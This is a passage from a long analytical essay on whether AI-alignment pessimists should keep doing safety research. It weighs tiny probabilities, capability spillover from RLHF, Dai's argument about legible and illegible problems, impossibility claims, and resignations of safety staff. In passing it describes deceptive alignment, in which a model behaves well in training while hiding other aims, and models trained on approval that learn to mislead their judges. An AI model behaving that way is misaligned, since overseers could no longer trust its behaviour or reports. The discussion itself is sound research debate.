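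By his own test, his "0%" figure from April 2022 was a problem if he meant it literally. A reader of the post raised this objection and, when asked for a threshold, suggested about 1 in 1,000 for something on the scale of AI alignment. The reader offered to withdraw the objection if the chance of success was above 1%.

Philosophers who want to ignore small chances disagree about how to do it. Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes one version, tail discounting, which sets aside the very best and very worst possible outcomes and judges an action by what remains. A clever trader could lead a person who follows it into paying for something they could have kept for free. According to a summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she thinks that discounting small chances does not undermine concern for the distant future. She rejects the argument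 that the risks of human extinction are too small to bother with. That argument does not apply to near-certain pessimists, who think the risk is enormous but face the problem that research may have almost no chance of reducing it.

Others accept that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is certain. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain by buying bednets or fund research into a form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy lives. The research has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success. Wilkinson calls a view fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. He finds fanaticism counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

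One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism uses a chain of trades. Most people would give up a sure benefit for a slightly less than certain chance of a far larger one, and would make the same kind of trade again. Someone who accepts every trade ends up with a minuscule chance of something vast, so anyone who refuses to end up there has to turn down an attractive trade somewhere. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. As for the feeling that the gamble is absurd, he doubts that anyone's intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. Jurors in one study were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

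Most pessimists do not need Wilkinson's argument, because the expected benefits are large enough without astronomical payoffs. About eight billion people are alive, so doubling the odds of survival from 5% would save about 360 million of them in expectation, and doubling them from 0.1% would save about 8 million. Wilkinson notes that in 2019 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated the cost of preventing a child's death with bednets at $3,710. At that price, saving 8 million lives would cost about $30 billion. No malaria charity could save that many people at that price, and nobody knows what doubling humanity's odds would cost, but a field that did it for a few billion dollars would be good value by ordinary standards.

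The mugging objection has little force against Soares, who puts the risk at 95% or more on the present course, or against the most pessimistic of the five MIRI researchers, whose figure is 98%. A 0.1% chance of success is borderline. It is the lowest figure Yudkowsky used in the post, apart from his rhetorical zero, and it matches the milder end of Yampolskiy's range. The reader's proposed threshold is also about 0.1%, and doubling a chance that small would still save millions of lives in expectation.

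At the other end of Yampolskiy's range, 99.999999%, doubling humanity's odds of survival would save about 80 living people in expectation, as many as $300,000 worth of bednets would. The research could look like a better buy only if one counted the vast number of people who might live in the future. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a new mugger appeals to those same stakes, using research on human extinction to take money from anyone who maximises expected value. A person who believed the 99.999999% figure would have to accept something like Wilkinson's conclusion or find other work. Yampolskiy's range therefore includes probabilities at which alignment research is still a fairly ordinary good cause, as well as ones at which only the mugger's reasoning could justify it.

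## Should pessimists plan for the cases in which their view is wrong?

The calculations so far treat a pessimist's estimate as a single number, but a pessimist can also be unsure of the reasoning behind it. They might think there is a 95% chance that alignment is far beyond today's researchers and a 5% chance that it is much easier than it looks. Research achieves almost nothing in the first case, so it seems sensible to choose projects for what they would achieve in the second.

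### The argument for weighting the hopeful case

Suppose someone puts 95% probability on a pessimistic model of alignment and 5% on a hopeful one. Suppose also that a year's work by a small team adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of success if the pessimistic model is right and 1 point if the hopeful model is right. The expected gain is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.051 points. About 98% of that gain comes from the hopeful model, which the person thinks is almost certainly wrong.

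| Belief in the hopeful model | Expected gain (percentage points) | Share from the hopeful model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.011 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 9% |

These shares matter when someone has to choose between projects. A project that adds 1 point in the hopeful case and nothing otherwise is worth 0.05 points to this person. A project that helps only in the pessimistic case would have to add more than 0.053 points there to be worth more, which is about fifty times what research normally adds in that case.

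Philosophers have used similar reasoning about ethics. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006), Ross argued that people choosing an ethical theory to act on should consider how probable each theory is and how much their choices matter if it is true. Under nihilism, no action is better or worse than any other, so choices don't matter and people can set the theory aside however probable it is. William MacAskill replied in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that Ross's principle leads to preference cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

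Pessimists about alignment don't need to settle this dispute. It is unclear how to include nihilism in an average because nihilism gives outcomes no value, but extinction has a value, though a terrible one. If no research project can change the probability of extinction in the hopeless case, that case adds the same amount to every project's expected value and doesn't affect the comparison between projects. It still matters to a pessimist deciding how hard to work.

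Some hopeful cases also matter more than others under this argument. Doubling the odds of success adds 16.7 percentage points to a 50% chance but only 0.5 to a 99% chance, because success is already nearly assured. Suppose a person gives 95% probability to a model in which the chance of success is 0.1%, 4% to one in which it is 50%, and 1% to one in which it is 99%. About 87% of the expected gain from doubling the odds comes from the model with a 50% chance, so this person should plan for a problem that is hard but manageable.

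### How much hope fits with near-certainty?

The same person's overall chance of success is about 3.1%, some thirty times the figure in the model they mostly believe. A person's overall estimate therefore limits how much weight they can give to a hopeful model. If that model gives a 50% chance of success, the probability they assign to the model can be at most twice their overall chance of success. Soares's figure of at least 95% for extinction on the present course allows a probability of up to 10% for the hopeful model. An overall chance of success of 0.1% allows up to 0.2%, and Yampolskiy's highest estimate allows up to two in a hundred million. Someone who holds that last estimate can't consistently justify research by a 5% chance that the problem is manageable.

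Studies of other risks give a reason to distrust figures that extreme. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined safety assessments of particle physics experiments and pointed out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such assessments contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake then matters far more than the calculated figure. Mistakes are common even in good journals. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses the Large Hadron Collider, cites research that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in Nature and the British Medical Journal.

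Ord and his co-authors applied this reasoning to their own paper. They wrote that their argument would still make a large difference even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. This is the mixture argument again, with most of the difference coming from the 10% chance that they were right.

A near-certain prediction of disaster may rest on a mistaken argument. If there is a 10% chance that the pessimists' main argument is wrong, and humanity has a 50% chance of success if it is, the overall chance of success is at least 5%. Yudkowsky replies that a mistake in the argument need not make the problem easier. When people are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, he wrote, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected. On this view, humanity might have only a 5% chance even if the argument is wrong, which lowers the overall chance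 to about 0.5%.

But for the overall chance to be as low as 0.1%, humanity's chance would have to be no more than 1% even if the argument failed. That is hard to accept if the argument is the main reason for expecting failure, though several independent arguments for pessimism would make it easier to accept.

*Probing the Improbable* also recommends testing an argument's predictions to find its flaws. In a written debate in late 2021, another researcher asked Yudkowsky what new predictions had come from expected utility theory, which underlies his account of how a powerful AI would pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that it had produced few, because people had already made the same predictions on shallower grounds. That may be true, but it gives outsiders few chances to catch a mistake, which is one reason to keep the probability of a mistake well above zero. A critic who finds an AI takeover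 plausible argues in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* that Yudkowsky's case for putting its probability above 98% does not stand up to scrutiny.

### Why Yudkowsky rejects the argument

In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky imagined someone with a clever scheme for saving the world and good reasons to think it would fail. The person wonders whether to act as if the scheme will work, because everyone dies anyway if those reasons are right. Yudkowsky said no, for three main reasons.

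One is his view that if humanity survived, the survivors would be people who had accepted how bad their situation was, kept trying to improve their chances, and were ready to use whatever turned out better than they had expected. Some piece of luck is much more likely than any particular one, and a person who has planned for only one will be badly placed to use any other.

This is a guess, and other writers imagine survival differently. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky describes a future in which it is cheap and easy to make roughly human-level AI systems pursue what people intend, so these systems greatly outnumber the misaligned ones. He grants that the problem may be extremely hard. He also writes in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* that with luck of this kind, fairly small amounts of progress could be decisive. People who survived this way would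 have needed some competent work on the systems they already had, but not an unusually clear view of their situation.

Yudkowsky's next reason is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. A researcher might assume that alignment is manageable, a careful company reaches superintelligence first, that company has time to spare, and governments restrain everyone else. If each assumption has a 10% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky wrote that if expected value could ever justify staking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". He added that people who reason this way usually don't count their assumptions.

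But if one assumption holds, others often become more likely. If alignment is manageable, for example, the careful company needs less time to spare. Suppose the first assumption has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four is then 1.25%, more than a hundred times higher than if each had an independent 10% chance. So people should estimate the joint probability, which they can do only if they have noticed the assumptions.

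The last reason is that plans in unfamiliar fields tend to work less well than expected. Yudkowsky thought that a scheme that looked certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that looked 40% likely to work had no chance. "No chance" is presumably an exaggeration, but even a smaller discount can change the result. If research in the hopeful case adds 0.01 points in practice instead of 1, the hopeful case's share of the expected gain falls from 98% to about a third.

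Discounting every project equally would leave their ranking unchanged, so the discount changes the result only if hopeful projects disappoint more than others do. Yudkowsky had reason to think they would, because someone who answers every objection with "otherwise we're all doomed anyway" has stopped looking for flaws in the plan.

He also thought that such schemes usually do harm, partly because they take resources from work that doesn't depend on a convenient assumption. Even a small harm can outweigh the benefit, because it occurs in the case the pessimist thinks most likely. A project that adds 1 point in the 5% case is a net loss if it subtracts more than about 0.053 points in the 95% case.

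### Does "play to your outs" lead to different choices?

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish argues that pessimists should plan for the cases in which they could still succeed, as a losing card player plans for the draws that could still win. He writes that this strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differs.

He shares Yudkowsky's worry about comfortable assumptions, but he distinguishes them from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan probably needs several of these, and he thinks it is reasonable to pick one and work on it, even if the others look unlikely. His distinction holds up when plans are compared by their chance of success. If every plan depends on the same unlikely event, that event lowers all their chances by the same factor and does not affect which plan is best. But if only one plan depends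 on it, and the event has a 10% chance, assuming it will happen makes that plan look ten times as likely to succeed as it is.

In 2022, Ladish and Yudkowsky would have given a researcher much the same advice. Ladish told a commenter that he didn't know of any outs, but that he was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would find one. Yudkowsky likewise wanted people to strengthen their general position so that they could use whatever luck came.

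Ladish and Yudkowsky would probably disagree about a researcher who thinks they have found an out. Ladish would want to know whether the out was real and, if so, would encourage the researcher to pursue it. Yudkowsky would expect the researcher to be wrong, and would prefer work that is still useful when its assumptions fail.

Several readers who replied to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought Ladish's phrase made mistakes of this kind more likely. One pointed out that it is easier to invent a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few reckless followers could outweigh many sensible ones. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but thought the bigger problem was how few people were trying to come up with good plans.

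Another reader noted that in a card game the worst win is better than the best loss, so players need not consider what they give up to win. Outside the game, a drastic measure might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but perhaps not if it improved them by 0.02%. Ladish rejected crazy and violent plans because they were unlikely to work. That doesn't answer the reader, who was asking about plans that were the best available but still not good enough to justify the pain they would cause.

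There was also a practical worry that a hundred people, each pursuing their own outs without shared leadership, could easily work at cross-purposes.

The two attitudes may still affect how well people work, but the evidence here is all personal reports. Ladish was not very confident that his phrase would suit people in general. One reader needed a period of mourning in 2017 but did not want that mood to last through the working day. That seems a reasonable compromise for anyone who finds both attitudes useful.

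### Betting on one piece of luck, or preparing for any

Researchers who want to make use of luck can identify in advance the forms it might take. Akash and Thomas listed nineteen "miracles" that might save humanity. Four involve new people and ideas entering the field, nine involve alignment being easier than expected, and six involve superintelligence taking longer to arrive. They suggest working backwards from each one to projects that would make it more likely or help people notice it in time. They worry that the word "miracle" encourages people to wait and hope.

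One item on the list is that neural networks may become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, because they may start to use human concepts. A researcher who bets on this could start by testing whether a larger model's concepts are easier to recognise than a smaller one's. The result would also be evidence about whether the bet was good. Another item is that some AI system may be capable enough to help with alignment research and still weak enough to align. Akash finds the arguments against this plausible, even likely to be right, but someone who bets on it could start by testing which research tasks current systems do well and whether people can check the results.

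Yudkowsky advised preparing for luck without guessing what it will be. In the 2021 debate, the other researcher asked whether he put the chance of a miracle saving humanity above or below 10%. He said below, but mostly because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. If there is a 10% chance of a lucky breakthrough and a 2% chance that people could use it if it came, the chance of being saved this way is 0.2%. Raising the 2% to 20% would raise the chance of being saved to 2%, even though the breakthrough is no more likely.

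He gave an example in a September 2021 chat that MIRI published. He had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments, which he called stupid, but trying them would require sizeable closed projects staffed by trustworthy people, and he didn't think these existed. He wanted to build such projects at once, because any world that got a breakthrough would plausibly need them. He argued that turning a breakthrough into a safe system would take time, and if companies kept their work secret only in the last few months, competitors would already have almost everything they needed. He thought that ideas known to all 150 people at a company would inevitably leak.

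Researchers have an incentive to publish because it earns them pay and status, but every publication can bring dangerous AI closer. Yudkowsky wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep results within small groups without losing pay or promotions. A researcher who agreed with him could decide which colleagues to trust with a dangerous result, or ask an employer to give credit for unpublished work. One participant in the chat thought Yudkowsky's project could be set up, since finding five trustworthy people did not seem impossible and money could buy the computing power.

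A reader of Ladish's post compared this kind of preparation to programming: "when you don't know where the bugs are, tidy up your codebase".

Even general preparation requires some guessing about what form the luck will take. Closed projects help most if it is a technical breakthrough that a small group can use, and much less if it is a change in public opinion or an insight that many scientists have to check. Yudkowsky worried in the same chat that widespread public fear could make it impossible to run a project that could use a breakthrough. One participant thought this might happen, but not with near certainty. MIRI has still made warning the public a large part of its work since then.

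General preparation is the better choice for someone with no strong view about where luck will come from, but someone with good reason to expect one kind of luck, and skills that suit it, does better with a specific bet.

### When it is sound to weight the hopeful case

A researcher can reasonably plan for the hopeful case if they can name one assumption and say how likely it is. For example, they might give a 5% chance that networks will use human concepts as they approach human ability, and expect their tools to help a great deal if so. Other people can then check whether the 5% fits with the researcher's overall estimate, and the researcher has a reason to reconsider the project if new evidence lowers it. If the concepts in larger models look no more familiar and the 5% falls to 0.5%, the project is worth a tenth as much, and another project may be better.

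Planning around a hopeful assumption becomes self-deception when the researcher adopts it because the alternative is hopeless, never says how likely it is, and makes another when the plan meets its next obstacle. Akash recommends working backwards from possible miracles but has also complained that some people overdo it, settling on the thought that beating China may be enough, that alignment may be far easier than people feared, or that some frightening incident will warn everyone in time. Any of these could be a reasonable bet if the person said how likely it was and revised that estimate as evidence came in.

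One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. As the evidence against it mounts, the person can't give it up because the stakes seem too high. The reader thought this person should choose a less ambitious project that doesn't depend on time travel being possible, such as flying cars.

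## Can alignment research make the outcome worse?

Low odds of success make alignment research a poor use of resources, but a person who wants it stopped has to think that it lowers humanity's chances. Some people who take the danger very seriously think this about at least part of the work. Even a small harm can matter to a pessimist, who expects little benefit to outweigh it.

### Capability spillover

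Safety research sometimes makes AI systems more powerful or easier to sell, and so brings superintelligence closer. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to train it on human judgements of its actions, and he wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study where it failed. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of investment into AI.

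Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted in January 2023. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. He guessed that he was among the top 100 people speeding up AI in those years but not the top ten, and that his work brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

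Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was measuring it against total yearly investment of $200–500 billion. He then guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went much more directly into general AI than most AI spending does. He later pointed to Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considered it unsellable. The claim that Microsoft trained it without RLHF was another commenter's guess, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

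The harm from losing a few weeks depends on what people would have done with them. If each extra year before superintelligence adds 2 percentage points to humanity's chances, mainly by making a halt more likely, then losing one to four weeks lowers those chances by 0.04 to 0.15 points, and losing 8 to 16 weeks lowers them by 0.3 to 0.6. To make up for a loss of 0.15 points, research would have to increase the chance of success by less than 1% of its current value if that chance is 50%, by about 3% if it is 5%, and by about 150% if it is 0.1%. Spillover therefore shortens the time available however hard alignment is, but an optimist can expect research to make up for the loss, while an extreme pessimist cannot.

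RLHF attracted an unusual amount of money, but other alignment research can also speed up AI development. The AI researcher Andrew Critch claims in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines". For example, an obedient model can write code for people building unsafe AI, and a truthful one can answer their questions. Companies also have their own reasons to pay for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has pointed out that companies cannot easily use opaque models where the law requires them to explain their decisions.

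Some of the spillover from safety research into AI capabilities is deliberate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. This makes companies more likely to adopt the designs, but it also makes their products better.

Soares accepts this trade-off for interpretability, which he supports. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected a field successful enough to matter to find serious capability improvements "before it saves us". He wanted researchers to stop publishing openly before then and share results only within a network of people committed not to use them to build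 stronger systems.

One reader replied that interpretability consists largely of software tools, which get better when thousands of people use them. The reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models. As of 2023, another reader knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models, both from the same lab.

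Pessimists who now rely on public persuasion have another reason not to count every acceleration of AI as a loss. MIRI became more hopeful about the public in 2023, just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown people what AI could do. Christiano thought an earlier "ChatGPT-style wakeup" might have been good, and Critch was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 so quickly. If they are right, the political attention made up for some of the lost time.

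### False reassurance

Research can also remove the signs of danger without removing the danger. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which describes a method for reading and adjusting a model's internal states, lists this among the risks of its own work. It says people might worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding other aims, and that developers or countries might then race harder.

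The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) compares AI safety measures to a rock climber's chalk. Chalk improves her grip, so it is a safety device, but it also lets her climb higher. If she is bound to fall eventually, chalk means she falls from a greater height. The paper applies the same reasoning to an AI system that keeps getting more powerful. If a later failure is certain to be worse, and a safety measure is certain to delay the first failure until the system is stronger, then the measure does more harm than good.

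The argument depends on both certainties. If the measure has some chance of preventing the fall, that chance has to be weighed against the extra height. The argument also needs an early fall that people can survive. If the first failure would kill everyone whenever it happened, a delay would give people more years of life, which is why the paper suggests that AI might do worse things than kill everyone. Soares's view comes close to meeting both conditions, since he thinks that today's systems are too weak to destroy humanity and that methods tested on them will probably fail later.

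Christiano doubts that withholding a fix would have this effect. He argues that developers who run into a problem RLHF can solve will use RLHF then or find a cruder fix, and that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. He thinks the critics overestimate how often superficial problems push people to find deep solutions. His reply is persuasive for widely known methods like RLHF, but weaker for a fix that only a few people could have found, since without it a problem might stay visible for years.

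### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, generalised the worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to allow deployment of an AI system while such a problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow deployment before anyone has solved them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value for preventing catastrophe and may do harm, much like work on capabilities.

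His own list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, suggests which problems he thinks are hidden. They include what moral claims are about, the possibility that AI will give people so much power that it corrupts their values, and whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy when people ask them to help with safety research. He thinks making such a problem visible is almost as good as solving it. But once it is visible, solving it can do more harm than good if others are still hidden.

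A rough model shows when alignment research makes the outcome worse. Suppose a visible problem, left unsolved, has a 2% chance of causing a halt, and humanity has a 50% chance of a good outcome after a halt. Solving the problem removes that chance of a halt but teaches researchers enough to multiply the odds of success without a halt by 1.2.

| Chance of success without a halt | Overall chance if the problem stays open | Overall chance if researchers solve it | Difference (percentage points) |
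|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | −1.0 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.2% | −0.8 |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 25.5% | 28.6% | +3.1 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 54.5% | +4.5 |

The same research helps if the chance of success is 25% and does harm if it is 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should want the problem left open if leaving it open has even a 0.04% chance of halting AI development. This is the clearest case in which near-certain pessimism makes research harmful rather than just low in value. It applies only to people who think a halt is possible, since someone who thinks no failure would ever stop the companies loses nothing by fixing the problem.

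Several of Dai's readers thought he had assumed too much here. One noted that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. These are reasonable doubts, though an embarrassing chatbot is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a failure that did serious damage.

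Dai replied that his argument then applies to whichever problems do hold up deployment. This keeps the argument valid, but it then counts against much less research. He thought these problems included models that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want humans to go extinct. Dai had started the post to understand why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One reader argued that Anthropic was very unlikely to slow down because of flaws in its model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and that without Carlsmith the company would build dangerous systems just as fast, with a worse spec.

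Working on visible problems may also help researchers solve hidden ones. Christiano made a version of this argument for RLHF, which he saw as a necessary step toward more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. He thought it was hard to make progress on advanced problems, or to convince anyone they were real, before basic solutions existed. Dai accepts that some visible problems may need to be solved first, but he would ask whether there are more deeply hidden problems safer to work on.

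John Wentworth, the researcher Duleba is studying with, shares much of Dai's suspicion for another reason. He thinks the methods people use to solve visible problems often make the hidden ones worse, and his main example is RLHF. Training a model to win approval could also reward it for misleading the people who judge it. Wentworth is not very worried that progress on visible problems makes people overconfident. If he is right about the methods, the research does damage even if its results never affect a decision to deploy.

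### Talent and legitimacy

Research also occupies people who could be doing other work. Dai observes, without giving figures, that problems hidden from leaders tend to be hidden from funders and researchers too, so the visible ones attract most of the effort. One of his readers, who also gave no figures, feared the opposite mistake, that his post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing".

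Fear of doing harm can also waste talent. Another participant in the discussion said that worry about spillover had scared people away from concrete alignment ideas, and that the lost progress outweighed the slowing of AI. Someone else had the impression that harmful capabilities had gained more than alignment had lost, but admitted that this would be difficult to study without bias.

Poor use of talent is a real loss, but it is a reason to move researchers into policy only if they would improve the odds of a good outcome more there, and some good mathematicians would not be good at persuading ministers.

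Researchers can also improve the reputation of the companies that employ them. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argues that a serious-looking safety team helps a company to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and market its products. In an email to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he added that companies could use the appearance of taking safety seriously to avoid tougher rules, such as a duty to document the copyrighted material in their training data. 80,000 Hours disagrees that safety research at these companies does net harm, and lists jobs there. The next section discusses whether a pessimist should take or keep such a job.

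The loss of political pressure would matter most to people who have given up on a technical solution and are counting on governments. It would matter to optimists too, since companies may not apply technical solutions unless rules require it. Ellen lists plausible ways in which companies benefit but gives no case in which a legislature dropped a rule because a company had a good safety team. The effect also depends little on the content of the research, since a company team that published nothing could provide the same political cover, while a university group could do the same work without providing much.

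### If safe superintelligence is impossible

These harms would be easier to accept if the research might succeed. Yampolskiy argues that it can't, because people cannot indefinitely control a system more intelligent than they are. That helps to explain why his estimates are so close to 100%. Ellen promotes another argument, by the philosopher Forrest Landry. According to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, any lasting alignment imposed from outside is "strictly impossible".

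Ellen's version, called substrate-needs convergence, works like natural selection. A self-sufficient general AI would consist of many pieces of hardware and code, which would change as machines made new parts and learned new behaviour. Changes that helped parts survive and multiply would spread, whether or not the system was trying to bring them about. Hardware can tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, so over a long enough time the conditions that suit machines would replace the ones that suit life. The more familiar concern is that an AI will seek power because power serves its goals. *The convergent dynamic we missed* instead describes external selection for needs that no part of the system has to represent, so giving the AI good goals would not remove the pressure.

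If the argument is sound, no alignment method can make such a system safe forever, and the only safe choice is not to build it. Research aimed at building it would have downsides and no lasting benefit. Christiano accepts a similar point about his own work on RLHF. He writes that if the approach behind it could never succeed, most of its benefits would be imaginary, which would be a powerful argument against it. He does not think anyone has shown that the approach could never succeed. He thinks the arguments for deceptive alignment make it plausible but are not strong enough to raise its probability from 50% to 90%.

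Landry's argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests. It concerns machine ecosystems that maintain themselves without people, over an unspecified period. It does not cover AI systems that depend on human factories, or address whether the next fifty years will go well. Research that made superintelligence safe for a century would not meet Landry's standard, but it would still be among the most valuable work ever done.

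A critic quoted in a discussion of *The Control Problem* agreed that containing an ever more intelligent AI was probably hopeless, but was working on an AI that would steer the world toward good outcomes without containment. The critic expected a single system to become dominant. Such a system could find and remove harmful changes among its own parts, much as an immune system removes diseased cells. Supporters of the impossibility argument answer that this policing would have to work almost perfectly for as long as the machines existed. That may be unachievable, but whether it is depends on error rates and engineering, so their answer does not prove impossibility.

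Mathematicians could prove that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass because they had exact definitions. "Aligned", "general" and "long term" are much less exact, so even someone who finds the impossibility argument convincing should allow for a mistake in it. Making the definitions exact enough for a proof would itself be technical research, and a proof that experts accepted might do more than campaigning to bring about a halt.

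### Research that can avoid these harms

Researchers have proposed ways to limit spillover from safety work into general capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that safety researchers report how their work affects both, and that they try to avoid advancing capabilities at all. For example, it favors work on honesty over work that raises a model's accuracy across the board. *Safetywashing* (2024) adds a test for benchmarks. If scores on a safety benchmark closely track general capability, more capable models will probably score higher anyway, so researchers should work on properties that do not improve with scale.

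These rules rely on researchers judging their own work, and a hopeful researcher can easily find a reason to think a project is harmless. *Representation Engineering* reports that its method has little effect on capabilities because it adjusts an existing model. That is a fair point, but a company may find an adjustable model easier to sell.

Dai's argument instead depends on the difference between exposing problems and fixing them. A pessimist who wants visible problems left open has good reason to support people who find new ones. Christiano favours building small examples of the failures that might eventually kill everyone, such as a model that cooperates until it can get away with cheating. One of Dai's readers noted that if attacks on AI safeguards keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the results support a more cautious policy. Experiments like these may be the only evidence that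 persuades officials who have no patience for philosophy. Making the failures realistic may require some of the methods that Dai's critics defend, because researchers can't see what goes wrong with training on human approval unless they train a model that way.

Fixing problems in AI systems also helps people now. Christiano compares refusing to improve AI systems in order to slow the industry with opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn people against taxation. The comparison understates what a pessimist thinks is at stake, but holding back a fix does leave people worse off who never agreed to it. Dai's post led one reader to care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological and nuclear threats that involve AI.

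That could be a mistake even on pessimistic assumptions. Suppose that leaving one such weakness open has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a halt, and that humanity again has a 50% chance after a halt and almost none without one. Fixing the weakness would then lead to about 40,000 more deaths in expectation, so it would be worth doing if it cut the chance of an attack that kills a million people by more than 4 percentage points. If the chance of causing a halt were 2%, as in the table, fixing the weakness would lead to about 80 million more deaths in expectation, which hardly any protection from attacks could justify. The pessimist therefore needs an estimate of how likely a particular failure is to stop the companies, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

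## Should pessimists leave safety jobs at AI companies?

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 made doubts about safety work a practical question for the people who do it. Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, left Anthropic in early September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first.

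The posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He could have stayed to fight for changes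 in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy with the next launch that it had little time for anything else, and he concluded that companies also need outside pressure, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*.

Neither man seems to have done alignment research. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and Robinson worked on transparency and on OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed. Marks leads research on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

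### Alexander's case for staying

Scott Alexander thought that calls for people to quit had gone too far. His essay "Against SURA" argues against a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to his definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, supporters of SURA want companies that take alignment seriously to stop building even if their rivals continue, and want countries to do the same. They also want employees who take alignment seriously to quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their employer is better than its competitors.

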